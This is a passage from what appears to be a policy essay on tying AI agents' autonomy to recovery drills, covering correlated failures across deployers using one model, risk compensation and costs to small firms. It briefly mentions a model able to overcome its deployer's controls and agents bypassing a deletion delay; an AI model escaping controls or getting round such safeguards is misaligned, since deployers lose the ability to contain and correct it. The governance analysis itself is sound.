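This objection defeats the rule for any model that can overcome its deployer's controls, because drill results are then no longer a sound basis for granting autonomy. The limit on autonomy has to be based on tests of the model instead, and a deployer that cannot contain the model should not give it access to anything important. For models without that ability, the objection limits what a drill can prove, but the rule is still useful for ordinary mistakes, such as the one at PocketOS.

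### When many deployers fail together

When a deployer runs a recovery drill, it assumes that outside help will be available. Suppose 100 deployers run the same model and rely on the same recovery contractor, which can help ten of them at a time. Each has a 1% chance of needing help on any given day. If their failures are independent, the chance that more than ten need help on the same day is less than one in ten million. If every failure comes from a fault in the shared model, all 100 need help on the same 1% of days. Each deployer needs help equally often in both cases, so their individual records would look the same.

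In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) call this kind of failure "monoculture collapse", in which agents built on similar models are vulnerable to the same inputs. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) warns that a few cloud and model providers could become single points of failure for critical services. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) describes how correlated mistakes can compound when agents in a financial market act on a shared state that their own actions change.

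Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, caution against relying on the comparison with farming, where planting a single crop raises the risk that all of it will fail. They doubt that using one algorithm for all hiring or lending decisions makes it more likely that some people are shut out everywhere. But their argument concerns who gets a job or a loan, which is a different problem from a fault that hits many companies in the same hour. *How are AI agents used?* gives a more direct reason for caution, because in March 2026 it described the structural risks of agents as mostly theoretical.

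Nagaraj and Lee calculate that adding more deployers never dilutes the risk from a shared model, and conclude that only prevention or less shared dependence can reduce it. Their conclusion is most convincing for irreversible harm, because recovery can also limit harm that is reversible. For example, 100 deployers with their own backups and staff can all restore their databases on the same afternoon.

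Shared failures narrow the rule, because a deployer's recovery results count only if it could get the same help while other deployers needed it too. They also make the rule harder to administer, since an authority would have to record which deployers share a model or a contractor, and perhaps limit how much all the agents on one model may do in total without approval.

### Whether good recovery encourages risk

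Someone who feels protected may take more risks, an effect known as risk compensation. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman concluded that US car safety standards had achieved nothing overall because drivers responded by taking more risks. According to *Give PrEP a chance*, later work proved this result wrong.

More recent evidence is mixed. Vertlib, Rosenzweig and colleagues (2023), in *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?*, compared speeding tickets for 6,318 car models in Israel. Each of three driver-warning systems was associated with about 11–14% more tickets. After the researchers accounted for how prone a model's drivers were to other violations, the association appeared only among violation-prone drivers. The study compared car models, not the same drivers before and after they got a system, so other differences may explain the result. For cyclists, *Effectiveness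 of bicycle helmets and injury prevention* reviewed several meta-analyses and found no clear sign that helmets led to riskier riding. It concluded that the reduction in deaths and serious injuries probably outweighs any increase in risky riding.

Banks are a closer comparison to deployers. *Stealing Deposits* (Calomiris and Jaremski, 2019) studies early state deposit insurance in the US. Insured depositors had less reason to avoid risky banks, and insured banks took more risk and competed aggressively for uninsured banks' deposits. When farm prices fell after the First World War, the insured systems collapsed with especially high losses.

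Deposit insurance moved the cost of bank failure onto others, whereas a company that restores its own database still pays for the work and bears the disruption. The temptation to take risks should therefore be greatest when an agent's mistakes harm outsiders. People may also become less careful without intending to. In interviews for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), AI users adjusted their checking to the perceived stakes, the time available and their confidence in the system, so staff who know that a mistake is easy to reverse may check less.

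A recovery condition builds in some risk compensation, because it lets deployers with better recovery give their agents more autonomy. If the retailer cuts its containment time for refunds from five minutes to two and a half, its agent may issue 20 refunds a minute instead of ten. The worst unrepaired loss from one failure is still £500. But if twice as many refunds lead to eight failures a year instead of four, the yearly unrepaired loss could rise from £2,000 to £4,000.

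The rule still holds, but this is another reason to add an error budget. The retailer could also use part of the benefit for safety, for example by allowing 15 refunds a minute instead of 20, though the agent would then do less extra work.

### Small deployers

Drills cost about the same no matter how many actions an agent takes. At the earlier estimate, quarterly drills for one class of action cost £6,000 a year. If a person paid £15 an hour takes 30 seconds to check a refund, each check costs 12.5p. Drills are then cheaper than approving every refund only if there are more than 48,000 refunds a year, or about 130 a day. A shop that issues ten a day can have someone approve them all for about £460 a year and needs no drills.

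The burden is heavier when requiring approval removes most of an agent's value. A small software company that has to approve every command its coding agent runs may gain little from it, while a larger competitor spreads the cost of recovery drills over hundreds of engineers. Laufer and colleagues also warn that putting all safety requirements on the companies that adapt AI could burden smaller firms and slow adoption.

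Suppliers could reduce the cost. A hosting company that delays every deletion by 48 hours, as Railway now does, could test that protection once for thousands of customers. Each customer would then only have to check that its own agent could not bypass the delay. But because these customers would all depend on the same supplier, it would also have to show that it could restore many of them at once.

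This objection only means that the rule is more burdensome. An authority could reduce that burden by exempting agents that can do little damage. The exemption should depend on the possible harm rather than the company's size, since PocketOS was small too.
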